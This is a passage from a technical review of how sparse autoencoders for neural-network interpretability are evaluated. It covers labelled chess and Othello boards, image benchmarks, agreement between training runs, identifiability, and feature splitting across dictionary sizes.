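Board games provide many more labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two small language models, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. Neither model received a picture of the board, but linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from their activations. The labels cover 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello (two colours on 64 squares). The chess labels also include strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

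Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the highest F1 that any single latent achieves in detecting a property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together predict the board. The researchers used 1,000 games to list the properties that each latent indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted a property whenever any latent listed for it fired, and calculated the F1 of the predicted board.

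| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Best SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents fire on arrangements of several pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Suppose four latents each fire on a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, depending on where the pawns are. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 is 0.4, even though the four together detect the knight perfectly. A coverage of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean the SAE found half of the properties.

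It is less clear whether the network itself represents single squares or arrangements. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, edited an Othello model's activations along directions that probes had found for single squares. The model then predicted the legal moves on the edited board almost perfectly, so its later layers respond to those directions. This suggests that the SAEs' arrangement latents come at least partly from the pressure for sparsity, as absorption does. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) argues instead that SAEs show more clearly how an Othello model combines features, while linear probes mainly detect whatever helps classification.

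Othello may also be unusually hard for SAEs. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that far more features are active at once in an Othello model than in language models. In some late layers, the average was close to 128, the number of dimensions in the model. An SAE that does badly on Othello might do better on text, where its assumption of sparsity is more plausible.

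### Scores that need no knowledge of the board

The model with random weights is an important control, because some properties are easy to guess. These are the chess results for six strategic properties:

| Property | Linear probe | SAE coverage | SAE coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
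| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The score of 0.96 for the queen is only slightly higher than the 0.93 from a model that has learned nothing. Players usually have their queen early in the game, so a latent that tracks the move number does nearly as well. The 0.54 for "can give check" is also weak evidence of learning. If a check were available in 35% of positions, a latent that always fired would have a precision of 0.35, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.52. The 0.90 for en passant, however, almost certainly reflects something that the chess model learned.

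Karvonen and colleagues removed another shortcut by ignoring pieces on their starting squares. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so the length of the move list is enough to guess much of the board. The chess model's first layer contains very little information about the board, yet an SAE trained on it had a reconstruction score of 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares were included. The score was 0.01 without them.

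### Black pieces and one's own pieces

All these scores rely on the assumption that the network divides the world in the same way as the labels. The game models show how this assumption can fail. People describe a board as having black and white pieces. Karvonen and colleagues recount that the first researchers to study the Othello model with these labels needed a nonlinear probe to read the board. Linear probes succeeded only after later researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The same was true of the chess model.

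Suppose an SAE has a perfect latent for "this square holds a piece of the player to move", and we score it against the label "black". If we count only positions where the square is occupied, and each colour is equally common on both players' turns, the latent's precision and recall are both 0.5, so its F1 is too. A useless latent that always fired would score 0.67. Combining the latents for "mine" and "yours" wouldn't help. A piece is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and no weighted sum of whose piece it is and whose turn it is can express this.

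A latent can also look strange only because the labels are wrong. One chess latent appeared to detect a knight on either e2 or e7, which seem unrelated. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it detects an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back row, which is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is.

They avoided the problem in their main tests by using only activations from just before White's moves, where "mine" always means white. This makes the scores fair under either set of labels, but we can't tell from a high score which of the two concepts a latent represents.

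### Collages of known objects

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach and builds the inputs from known parts. In its soft identifiability benchmark, every image is a collage of four objects, such as different gems, from a set of 9 to 20. There are 12 datasets of 2,000 images each. Fel and colleagues passed the images through a pretrained vision network and trained SAEs on the activations, with exactly one latent per object. For each object, they found the latent and threshold that best indicated whether it was in the image. The score is the average accuracy across objects.

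Ordinary SAEs scored between 0.80 and 0.83 across four vision networks, about the same as principal component analysis, a much older method that isn't designed to find sparse features. Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE scored about 0.95 to 0.96.

The scores of ordinary SAEs are less impressive than they look, because most objects are absent from any one image. If all c objects in a set are equally common, a latent that never fires is right on 1 − 4/c of the images, which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20. If the set sizes were spread evenly between 9 and 20, this baseline would average about 0.71. Ordinary SAEs would then have achieved only about a third to two-fifths of the possible improvement over it, and archetypal SAEs more than four-fifths.

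The archetypal SAE used the same activations as the ordinary SAEs and could detect most of the objects with one latent each, so the ordinary SAEs' low scores can't be due to the network failing to represent the objects.

But the archetypal design may suit this benchmark unusually well, because it requires every direction to equal or nearly equal a weighted average of real activations. Averaging the activations for collages that contain a ruby gives the ruby's contribution plus a typical mixture of the other objects' contributions. Makelov and colleagues did almost the same calculation with labels.

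In a second test, Fel and colleagues replaced human labels with the weight vectors of the network's final layer, one for each class of image, because the network certainly uses those directions. They found the latent closest in direction to each class vector and averaged the cosine similarities. With about 32,000 latents on one vision network, the average was 0.29 for a TopK SAE and 0.50 for a relaxed version of the archetypal SAE. A perfect dictionary might still score below 1. If the vector for "rabbit" gives equal weight to four perpendicular features, such as ears and fur, its cosine similarity with each is only 0.5.

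### Annotated photographs

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from two vision networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the latents with existing human annotations of two sets of photographs. One set shows birds, annotated with attributes such as belly pattern, and the other shows everyday scenes, annotated with the objects in them.

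Their method allows for labels that cover several of the network's features. Suppose a network has separate features for gulls, ducks and sparrows but none for birds in general, and the three are equally common. Even if an SAE finds all three features, its best single latent for the label "bird" has a precision of 1 and a recall of only 1/3, for an F1 of 0.5. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each label to as many as three latents:

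1. Choose the latent whose firings best match the label.
2. Set aside the images on which it fires, and choose the latent that best matches the label on what remains.
3. Predict the label whenever any of the chosen latents fires, and stop when another latent no longer improves F1.

In the bird example, F1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 1. This corrects an unfairly low score, but it can also hide a failure, because the score would also be 1 if the network had a single "bird" feature that the SAE had wrongly split into three latents.

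The procedure works for labels that mean "any of these", but not for labels that mean "all of these at once". Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might split into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Predicting the label when either latent fires would wrongly include every bird with striped wings, so the rule should require both to fire.

Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE. After this correction, matching several latents worked better than matching one, but every SAE design still scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations.

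A latent can match a label without responding to the concept itself. If striped bellies are common among forest birds, a latent for leaves will match "striped belly" fairly well. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a solid belly and with a striped one. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. Their TAPAScore is

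TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Here Δadd is the average change in whether any latent matched to the added attribute fires, and Δrem is the same average for the removed attribute. If the "striped" latents switch on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" latents switch off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5), or 1.1.

The score fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, as it should. The matching scores also fell clearly. Some existing scores for vision SAEs hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

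The two new scores sometimes disagreed. As TopK dictionaries for the bird photographs grew, their latents matched the annotations better, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. In the everyday scenes, the two scores were almost uncorrelated across SAEs when several latents could match a label. Some matches in large dictionaries therefore seem to depend on things that merely accompany the concept.

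The TAPAScore, which Klotz and colleagues describe as a test of causal alignment, tests whether changing the concept in the image changes the latent. It doesn't show that the network uses the latent, because the test edits the image, not the activation.

### What a low score can mean

When an SAE has no good latent for a label, the first check is whether a linear probe can read the label from the full activations. This check alone doesn't show why the SAE lacks such a latent, because some of the possible explanations predict the same probe result.

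| Explanation | Linear probe | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE missed a feature that the network has | Accurate | Another SAE finds it in the same activations, or editing along the probe's direction has the expected effect |
| The label covers several of the network's features | Often accurate | Several latents together match the label |
| The label cuts across the network's features | Inaccurate | A nonlinear probe is accurate, and a linear probe works with different labels |
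| The network doesn't represent the concept | Inaccurate | A nonlinear probe also fails, or does no better than on a network with random weights |

The repeated names that SAEs missed in GPT-2 Small fit the first explanation, and "black" in the Othello model fits the third. The fork in chess is harder to classify. The probe's F1 was only 0.68, so Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the chess model represents forks linearly and leave open whether it represents them at all. But a probe on the model with random weights scored only 0.01, so the trained model's activations contain some information about forks. Comparing the SAE's score of 0.38 with 0.68 would be fairer than comparing it with 1.

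The first two explanations are the hardest to tell apart. A probe for "bird" can add up the directions for gulls, ducks and sparrows and be as accurate as a probe that has found a single "bird" feature. Editing along the combined direction might also work. Baldwin's edits therefore show that the Othello model responds to the labelled directions, but not that each direction is an indivisible feature.

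Makelov and colleagues compare this risk to judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree. They reduce the risk by first checking that their labels fit the network's computation, and by letting the control test use whichever latents work best. A more expressive set of labels led to roughly the same directions after a change of variables, but they acknowledge that a fundamentally different set could fit the network just as well.

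## Agreement between training runs

Researchers can compare two SAEs without choosing any labels. In the simplest comparison, two training runs use the same activations and settings and differ only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. If the activations have a unique set of true features and training finds it, both runs should produce the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents.

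### What disagreement rules out

If two training runs produce different dictionaries, at most one can be the network's true set of features. The amount of disagreement also limits how many true features the runs can have recovered. Suppose a network has 100 true features and each SAE has 100 latents. If each run recovered 80 features, at least 60 of them would appear in both. If the two SAEs have only 30 latents in common, they can have recovered at most 65 features each on average.

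This calculation assumes that the SAE has enough latents for every true feature. With 1,000 true features, two SAEs with 100 latents could each find 100 of them and have none in common. The calculation also assumes that latents match true features exactly. If two latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the same true feature and their errors are unrelated, their similarity with each other is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so two fairly accurate runs can seem to disagree.

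Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because every run can be wrong in the same way. Principal component analysis gives the same directions each time, but they are always perpendicular, so it can't recover features whose directions aren't. In the animal and elephant example, the absorbed dictionary has a lower training loss than the true one, so every successful run should end up with it. The runs would agree perfectly, but their matching score against the true features would be only 0.85.

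Separate runs should also agree on the wrongly mixed latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too low, because the mixing follows the correlations in the data, not the seed. In their five-feature model, the first feature tends to fire together with each of the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a component of the first feature but no component of the other three.

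### How much two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order. They matched the two SAEs' latents one to one, as for the matching score, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

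For SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, 42% of latents met this standard. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the study, 30% did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's latents are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

The percentages depend on the threshold of 0.7, which isn't entirely arbitrary because the similarities on Pythia formed two groups, one of close matches and one of latents whose partners were mostly unrelated to them. The pairing method matters less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) allowed several latents to match the same partner and found nearly the same matches as with one-to-one pairing.

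Agreement between runs depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that SAEs with only 15 latents, trained with five seeds, had an average of 93% of latents in common between runs under a similar matching rule. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents or let more of them fire, and rose with longer training.

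Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case of the effect of L0. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds and a billion tokens. With 64 latents active at a time, about 64% of all latents had a match in both other runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active and to 3% with 256. Most latents in the SAEs with 256 active had nearly stopped firing, but even among those still in use, only about 16% had matches in both other runs. The activations have just 512 dimensions, so a code with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and many different dictionaries can probably fit the data.

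In all three of these larger studies, the runs also used the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues expect this to make the latents easier to match, so runs that differed in every random choice might agree less.

Agreement between runs can distinguish a trained network from a random one even when interpretability scores do not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random weights. Descriptions of the latents could score well for both networks, but the share of latents that recurred in nearly every run was far smaller for the random one. The recurrence of latents on GPT-2 therefore depends at least partly on what the network has learned.

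### A matching score between runs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. They measure it with the matching score, using a second run's dictionary in place of the true features. Unlike the share of latents above a threshold, this score averages over all latents, so partial matches count too. They say two or three runs are usually enough for a stable estimate.

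Song and colleagues' theoretical case concerns TopK SAEs and builds on Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, which requires that no two sparse codes give the same activation. They prove that an SAE meets this requirement if decoding any code with k active latents, and then encoding the result, returns the original code. If two different codes gave the same activation, the encoder would have to return both of them for a single input, but it returns only one. If two SAEs meet this condition and also reconstruct sufficiently varied data perfectly, their dictionaries must be the same up to order and scale.

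When there are more features than dimensions, no one-step encoder can recover every sparse code exactly, so the round-trip test is too strict for the SAEs it is meant to cover. Song and colleagues ask for only an approximate round trip in practice, but their proof covers the exact case. An SAE that fails the test might still never decode two different sparse codes to the same activation, since passing is sufficient for this but not necessary. But the theorem also uses about 10¹³³ different codes for a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 20 active. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on a language model as evidence of consistency, not as a guarantee that the features are identifiable.

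They then compared agreement with recovery on synthetic data, with 16 features in eight dimensions and three active at a time. TopK SAEs had a matching score of 0.97 against the true features, and ReLU SAEs scored 0.63. For both designs, agreement between runs followed recovery throughout training and ended at a similar value. However, the ReLU score is close to chance. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score about 0.6, because eight dimensions leave little room for them to differ. The experiment therefore shows that agreement can distinguish near-perfect recovery from almost none, but not that it can measure partial recovery.

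The two scores separated when the dictionary had the wrong size:

| True features | Latents | Score against true features | Score between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many latents, several can match the same feature well, and different runs learn different sets of near-duplicates. The gap is also partly due to the scoring, because the first score counts only the best 80 latents and the second counts all 160. Song and colleagues describe agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. Agreement was lower than recovery in both of these cases, but this can't be a general rule, since agreement is 1 and recovery is 0.85 in the elephant example.

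### Results on language models

Song and colleagues trained seven designs on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, and on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536. For each design, they reported the setting with the highest agreement. The table compares six of the designs with Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2. Those results come from SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 60. The last column shows the share of latents that recurred in at least 95% of the other runs.

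| Design | Score between runs, Pythia | Score between runs, Gemma | Latents that nearly always recur, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 | not tested |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 | not tested |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% |
| ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% |

The studies disagree about which designs are stable. ReLU SAEs were the least stable in Song and colleagues' results but the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues', and Paulo and Belrose also found them more stable than TopK SAEs. Dead latents are a likely reason for the disagreement. Many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia rarely or never fired, and these matched poorly between runs, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term to revive dead latents. Their ReLU SAEs were more stable than their TopK SAEs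 but reconstructed less well, with an explained variance of 0.83 compared with 0.89.

Ranking designs by agreement also gives a different order from ranking them by how well they recover known features. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly higher than BatchTopK SAEs on matching the true features, but here Matryoshka SAEs from different training runs agree with each other much less than BatchTopK SAEs do. A researcher who chose a design by agreement alone could therefore reject one that recovers more true features.

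Choosing L0 by agreement carries a similar risk, because agreement may favour an SAE that makes the same mixtures every time. Song and colleagues recommend trying several values of k and looking for high agreement, but warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean k is too low. On Pythia, the best k for TopK was 20, the lowest value they tried. On Gemma it was 80, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had used the overlap between latents to arrive at an L0 of about 200 for the same model. The two studies used dictionaries of different sizes, so the values needn't match exactly.

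An average also hides large differences between latents. In TopK SAEs on Pythia, latents' average similarity with their partners was 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data in which some groups of features were much more common than others. The SAE used a disproportionate share of its latents for the common groups, leaving too few for the rare ones. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that latents for a rare concept will agree between runs.

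Latents with similar directions tend to have similar descriptions. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both latents in a pair and rate how similar the descriptions were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. In one close pair, both latents fired on "births" in Wikipedia category tags. In a poor match, one latent fired on mathematical markup and the other at the start of code blocks. This shows that cosine similarity reflects what the latents respond to, but not that the network uses them. Song and colleagues say that agreement is no substitute for testing whether an explanation is faithful to the network.

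### The same directions with different codes

Song and colleagues' score compares only dictionaries, but Nelson and colleagues' definition of identifiability also includes the codes. Suppose we train two SAEs independently on unlimited data, then reorder the latents of one and flip signs where necessary to match the other. The SAE is nearly identifiable if the two dictionaries differ by at most a small amount and the two codes do too on almost every input. Testing this doesn't require knowing the true features, but near-identifiability is only a precondition for finding them, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge.

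The second requirement is necessary because a stable dictionary doesn't always determine the codes. To prove this, Nelson and colleagues build a dictionary with two perpendicular directions and two more that lie between them in the same plane. Every point in the plane is a weighted sum of the first two directions, and also of the other two. Two SAEs could therefore have the same dictionary and reconstruct every activation equally well, yet activate different latents.

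Such ambiguity can't arise if the directions that matter on a given input are close to perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues' approximate restricted isometry property requires this only for combinations of latents that occur on pairs of real inputs. They estimate it on a trained SAE as follows:

1. Encode an input and select the 2k latents with the strongest readings, or 80 if the SAE normally keeps 40.
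2. For each selected latent, add up the squares of its cosine similarities with the other 79.
3. Average these sums over the 80 latents, and then over many inputs.

Latents with strong readings on the same input tend to point in similar directions, so the first step deliberately picks difficult sets. The result is still an average, and the theorem depends on the worst case, so a low value suggests that the condition holds but doesn't prove it.

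Unlike a TopK SAE, Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE (iSAE) keeps the k readings that are largest in absolute value (AbsTopK), so one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. It also penalizes the overlap measured above during training. A second version, iSAE-ME, adds the five-step encoder. On synthetic data, these changes together raised the between-run matching score from 0.61 to nearly 1. The results on real activations are mixed. The table gives the matching score and, in brackets, roughly how many of the 40 active latents two runs share on a typical input.

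| Design | Pythia-160M | DINOv2, a vision network |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 (23) | 0.84 (27) |
| AbsTopK alone | 0.87 (31) | 0.86 (27) |
| iSAE | 0.86 (28) | 0.85 (29) |
| iSAE-ME | 0.80 (22) | 0.81 (21) |

On Pythia, the whole improvement comes from allowing negative readings. The overlap penalty makes agreement slightly worse, although it helps when a separate solver computes the codes from the finished dictionaries. On DINOv2, the penalty improves agreement on the codes. The five-step encoder reconstructs best on both networks, but its runs agree less than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. Greater agreement has little effect on detecting concepts, since all four designs have a sparse probing accuracy of about 0.91 on Pythia.

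The theorem behind the iSAE has changed since it was accepted for publication. With help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues translated their proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and found that one assumption, about how varied the codes are, was too weak. The repaired theorem has the same conclusion but assumes that whenever a set of latents fires together, their strengths vary freely over some range.

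### More training data

If runs disagree because they haven't seen enough data, longer training should solve the problem. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much data SAEs need. They trained four SAE designs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used three language models and kept the number of training steps the same.

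On many scores, the small runs came close to the reference. The loss after replacing Gemma 2 2B's activations with reconstructions was nearly as good at 25 million tokens as at 500 million. Sparse probing barely changed, and interpretability sometimes got worse with more data. The latents themselves were much slower to converge. These are the results for two designs on Gemma, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule:

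| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared latents | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

A latent has the "same partner" if the encoder and decoder pairings both match it to the same latent in the reference SAE. To count as shared, it must also have similarities of at least 0.7. In the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, two-thirds of the latents had the same partner under both pairings, but hardly any pointed in the same direction as that partner. Having the same partner is a weak standard. In one pair with low similarity, the first latent responded to the word "average" and the second to mathematical formatting.

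Ghosh and colleagues conclude that SAEs can behave alike without having the same features. This is further evidence that reconstruction and task scores are no substitute for checking the dictionary. According to their theoretical analysis, more data brings the training losses of two runs closer to the same function, but the runs will find the same features only if that function has a single best solution and training reaches it.

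Their percentages are harder to interpret as evidence about the effect of seeds. Two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds wouldn't match perfectly either, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap more data would close. The small runs and the reference may also have started from the same weights. In two of three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights differed. If the runs did share starting weights, independent runs would probably agree less.

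Studies that vary the seed suggest that more training data reduces disagreement between runs but doesn't eliminate it. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 active latents. Among the latents they could classify as stable or unstable, the share that recurred across runs rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that recurred in at most 5% of other runs fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%.

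### Different samples of one larger set

Defenders of SAEs can reply that disagreement between runs doesn't make any latent false. If a network has far more features than an SAE has latents, each run might find a different subset of the true features. Some of Paulo and Belrose's unshared latents do look like real concepts. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the latent matched to it in the other run fires on fragments of words. On this view, researchers should train several SAEs and combine their latents.

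In the simplest version of this idea, every feature is equally likely to be in a run's selection. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment on Pythia, two runs shared 42% of their latents, so a latent from one run would have a 0.58 probability of being missing from any other run, and a probability of 0.58⁸, or about 1%, of being missing from eight others. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each one had no match in any of the other eight. That share fell only slowly as they added more SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

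Runs could still be sampling from one set of features if some were much easier to find than others. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained each latent. About half of the latents appeared in at least 95% of the runs, about 10% appeared in at most 5%, and the other 40% or so fell in between. The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Removing unstable latents also affected reconstruction and the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even at four times the number. These results are consistent with a long list of rare, minor features from which each run finds a few.

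Gerasimov and colleagues favour another explanation, in which runs divide the same region of activation space in different ways. The unstable latents of one run occupied fewer dimensions than its stable latents, and roughly the same dimensions as the unstable latents of other runs. They showed how this could happen in a synthetic experiment with 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. Separate SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly. In this case, combining the latents of many runs would produce a long list of mixtures rather than the 20 missing features.

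GPT-2 resembles this experiment only loosely. Its unstable latents effectively spanned about 60% of its 768 dimensions, far more than a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises in this way. Lim and colleagues' results also complicate this explanation. Latents with many close neighbours in the same dictionary were more likely to recur, although the researchers had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region should offer more ways to place the directions. Crowding predicted stability better than any of the other five statistics they took from a single run. Paired latents did fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation.

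The most practical way to test the reply is to combine latents from several runs into one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues did this by removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 latents that recurred most often, and briefly training the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench, while an SAE built from the least common latents reconstructed them much worse. Combining runs therefore provides recurring latents that a single run lacks, as the reply predicts. But further training made some of the selected latents drift towards directions that recur less often, so part of the instability seems to come from the training loss itself.

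## Agreement between dictionary sizes and datasets

Two training runs can agree perfectly and still give the wrong level of detail. If a researcher retrains an SAE with twice as many latents, a latent for "animal" might stay the same, split into latents for particular animals, or disappear. If the network has one true set of concepts, a larger SAE should find the same concepts as a smaller one, plus others. An SAE trained on different text should also find many of the same concepts.

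### Canonical units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is unique if it has no alternatives, which agreement between training runs is meant to test. It is complete if a larger dictionary would add nothing, and atomic if none of its units can be divided into smaller ones. Zhang and Wang object that researchers often demand atomicity and completeness without explaining why they are necessary. In their framework, a unit is atomic only relative to a chosen kind of explanation, whereas Leask and colleagues use the term in a stronger sense, to mean a basic building block of the network's computation.

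The main reason to doubt that SAEs find such units is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, this latent split into three, which fired on letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes plain text. Shi and colleagues distinguish splitting from absorption, in which the SAE still has a general latent.

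The three narrow latents may be the true features, which the small SAE had to merge. Alternatively, the network may have a general base64 feature and separate features for letters and digits, and the large SAE may have learned combinations of them.

Leask and colleagues explain why training might favour latents that combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. An SAE with six latents can learn these features and use two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can learn a latent for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square needs only one. The larger SAE reconstructs the activations equally well with half the L0, so a sparsity penalty favours it, even though the true features are the individual colours and shapes.

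### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

To find out what larger SAEs add, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with sizes doubling from 768 latents to 98,304. They then copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the combined SAE now represents the same thing twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they counted latents as novel if their cosine similarity to the closest latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, because adding such latents usually reduced the error.

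By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all of them reduced the error by almost 10%. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, so retraining alone can't account for so many novel latents.

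Unsurprisingly, 768 latents are too few for a layer with 768 dimensions, but the larger SAEs showed no sign of reaching a complete set either. The mean squared error fell with every doubling of the number of latents, from 2.72 for the smallest SAE to 1.14 for the largest, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44.

The other latents in the larger SAEs overlapped with ones in the smaller SAEs. When Leask and colleagues swapped in groups of them for their counterparts, L0 almost always fell, as expected from the blue square example. Some of these latents also resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, whereas each should resemble only one if larger SAEs only split general concepts into narrower ones.

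### Dividing latents into parts

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of another SAE, trained on GPT-2. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each direction from an average of four of its own 2,304 latents. It rebuilt the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein from latents that correspond to scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

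The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The language model GPT-4o mini could also often identify a latent from descriptions of its parts, picking the right one from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The parts resembled latents from an ordinary SAE of size 3,072. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the most similar latent from a small SAE and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE did almost as well. They infer that latents in large SAEs often combine latents that smaller SAEs find. They conclude that no single size is likely to give a complete dictionary of atomic features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist and did not test very large SAEs.

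Chance can't explain the 55% that the meta-SAE captures, since by a rough calculation the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture less than a tenth of a random vector in 768 dimensions. But the network might still have a single, indivisible Einstein feature whose direction is partly aligned with those for scientists and Germans, so that whatever responds to scientists also responds somewhat to Einstein. A meta-SAE would then find the same parts. "Famous", "German" and "scientist" also describe Max Planck, so some of what is specific to Einstein may be in the 45% that the meta-SAE misses.

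How easily latents divide also depends on how the researcher trains the SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the directions of the largest BatchTopK SAE but 42% for a Matryoshka SAE. The BatchTopK directions shared more structure as the dictionary grew, while the amount shared by the Matryoshka directions stayed about the same. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a method that trains the main SAE and the meta-SAE together, and penalises the main SAE when the meta-SAE can easily rebuild its directions. This should make latents harder to divide, but it could also push apart directions that the network itself places close together.

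### A theory with atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the opposite assumption, that atomic features exist, and work out what SAEs should then find. Their postulate is that every activation is exactly

f(x) = Az(x)

Here A is a fixed dictionary of M directions, and the code z(x) lists the features' strengths on the input x. At most K strengths are positive, and the rest are zero. The dictionary must also satisfy the lower bound in the restricted isometry property for codes with up to 2K active features, so each activation has only one code with at most K active features.

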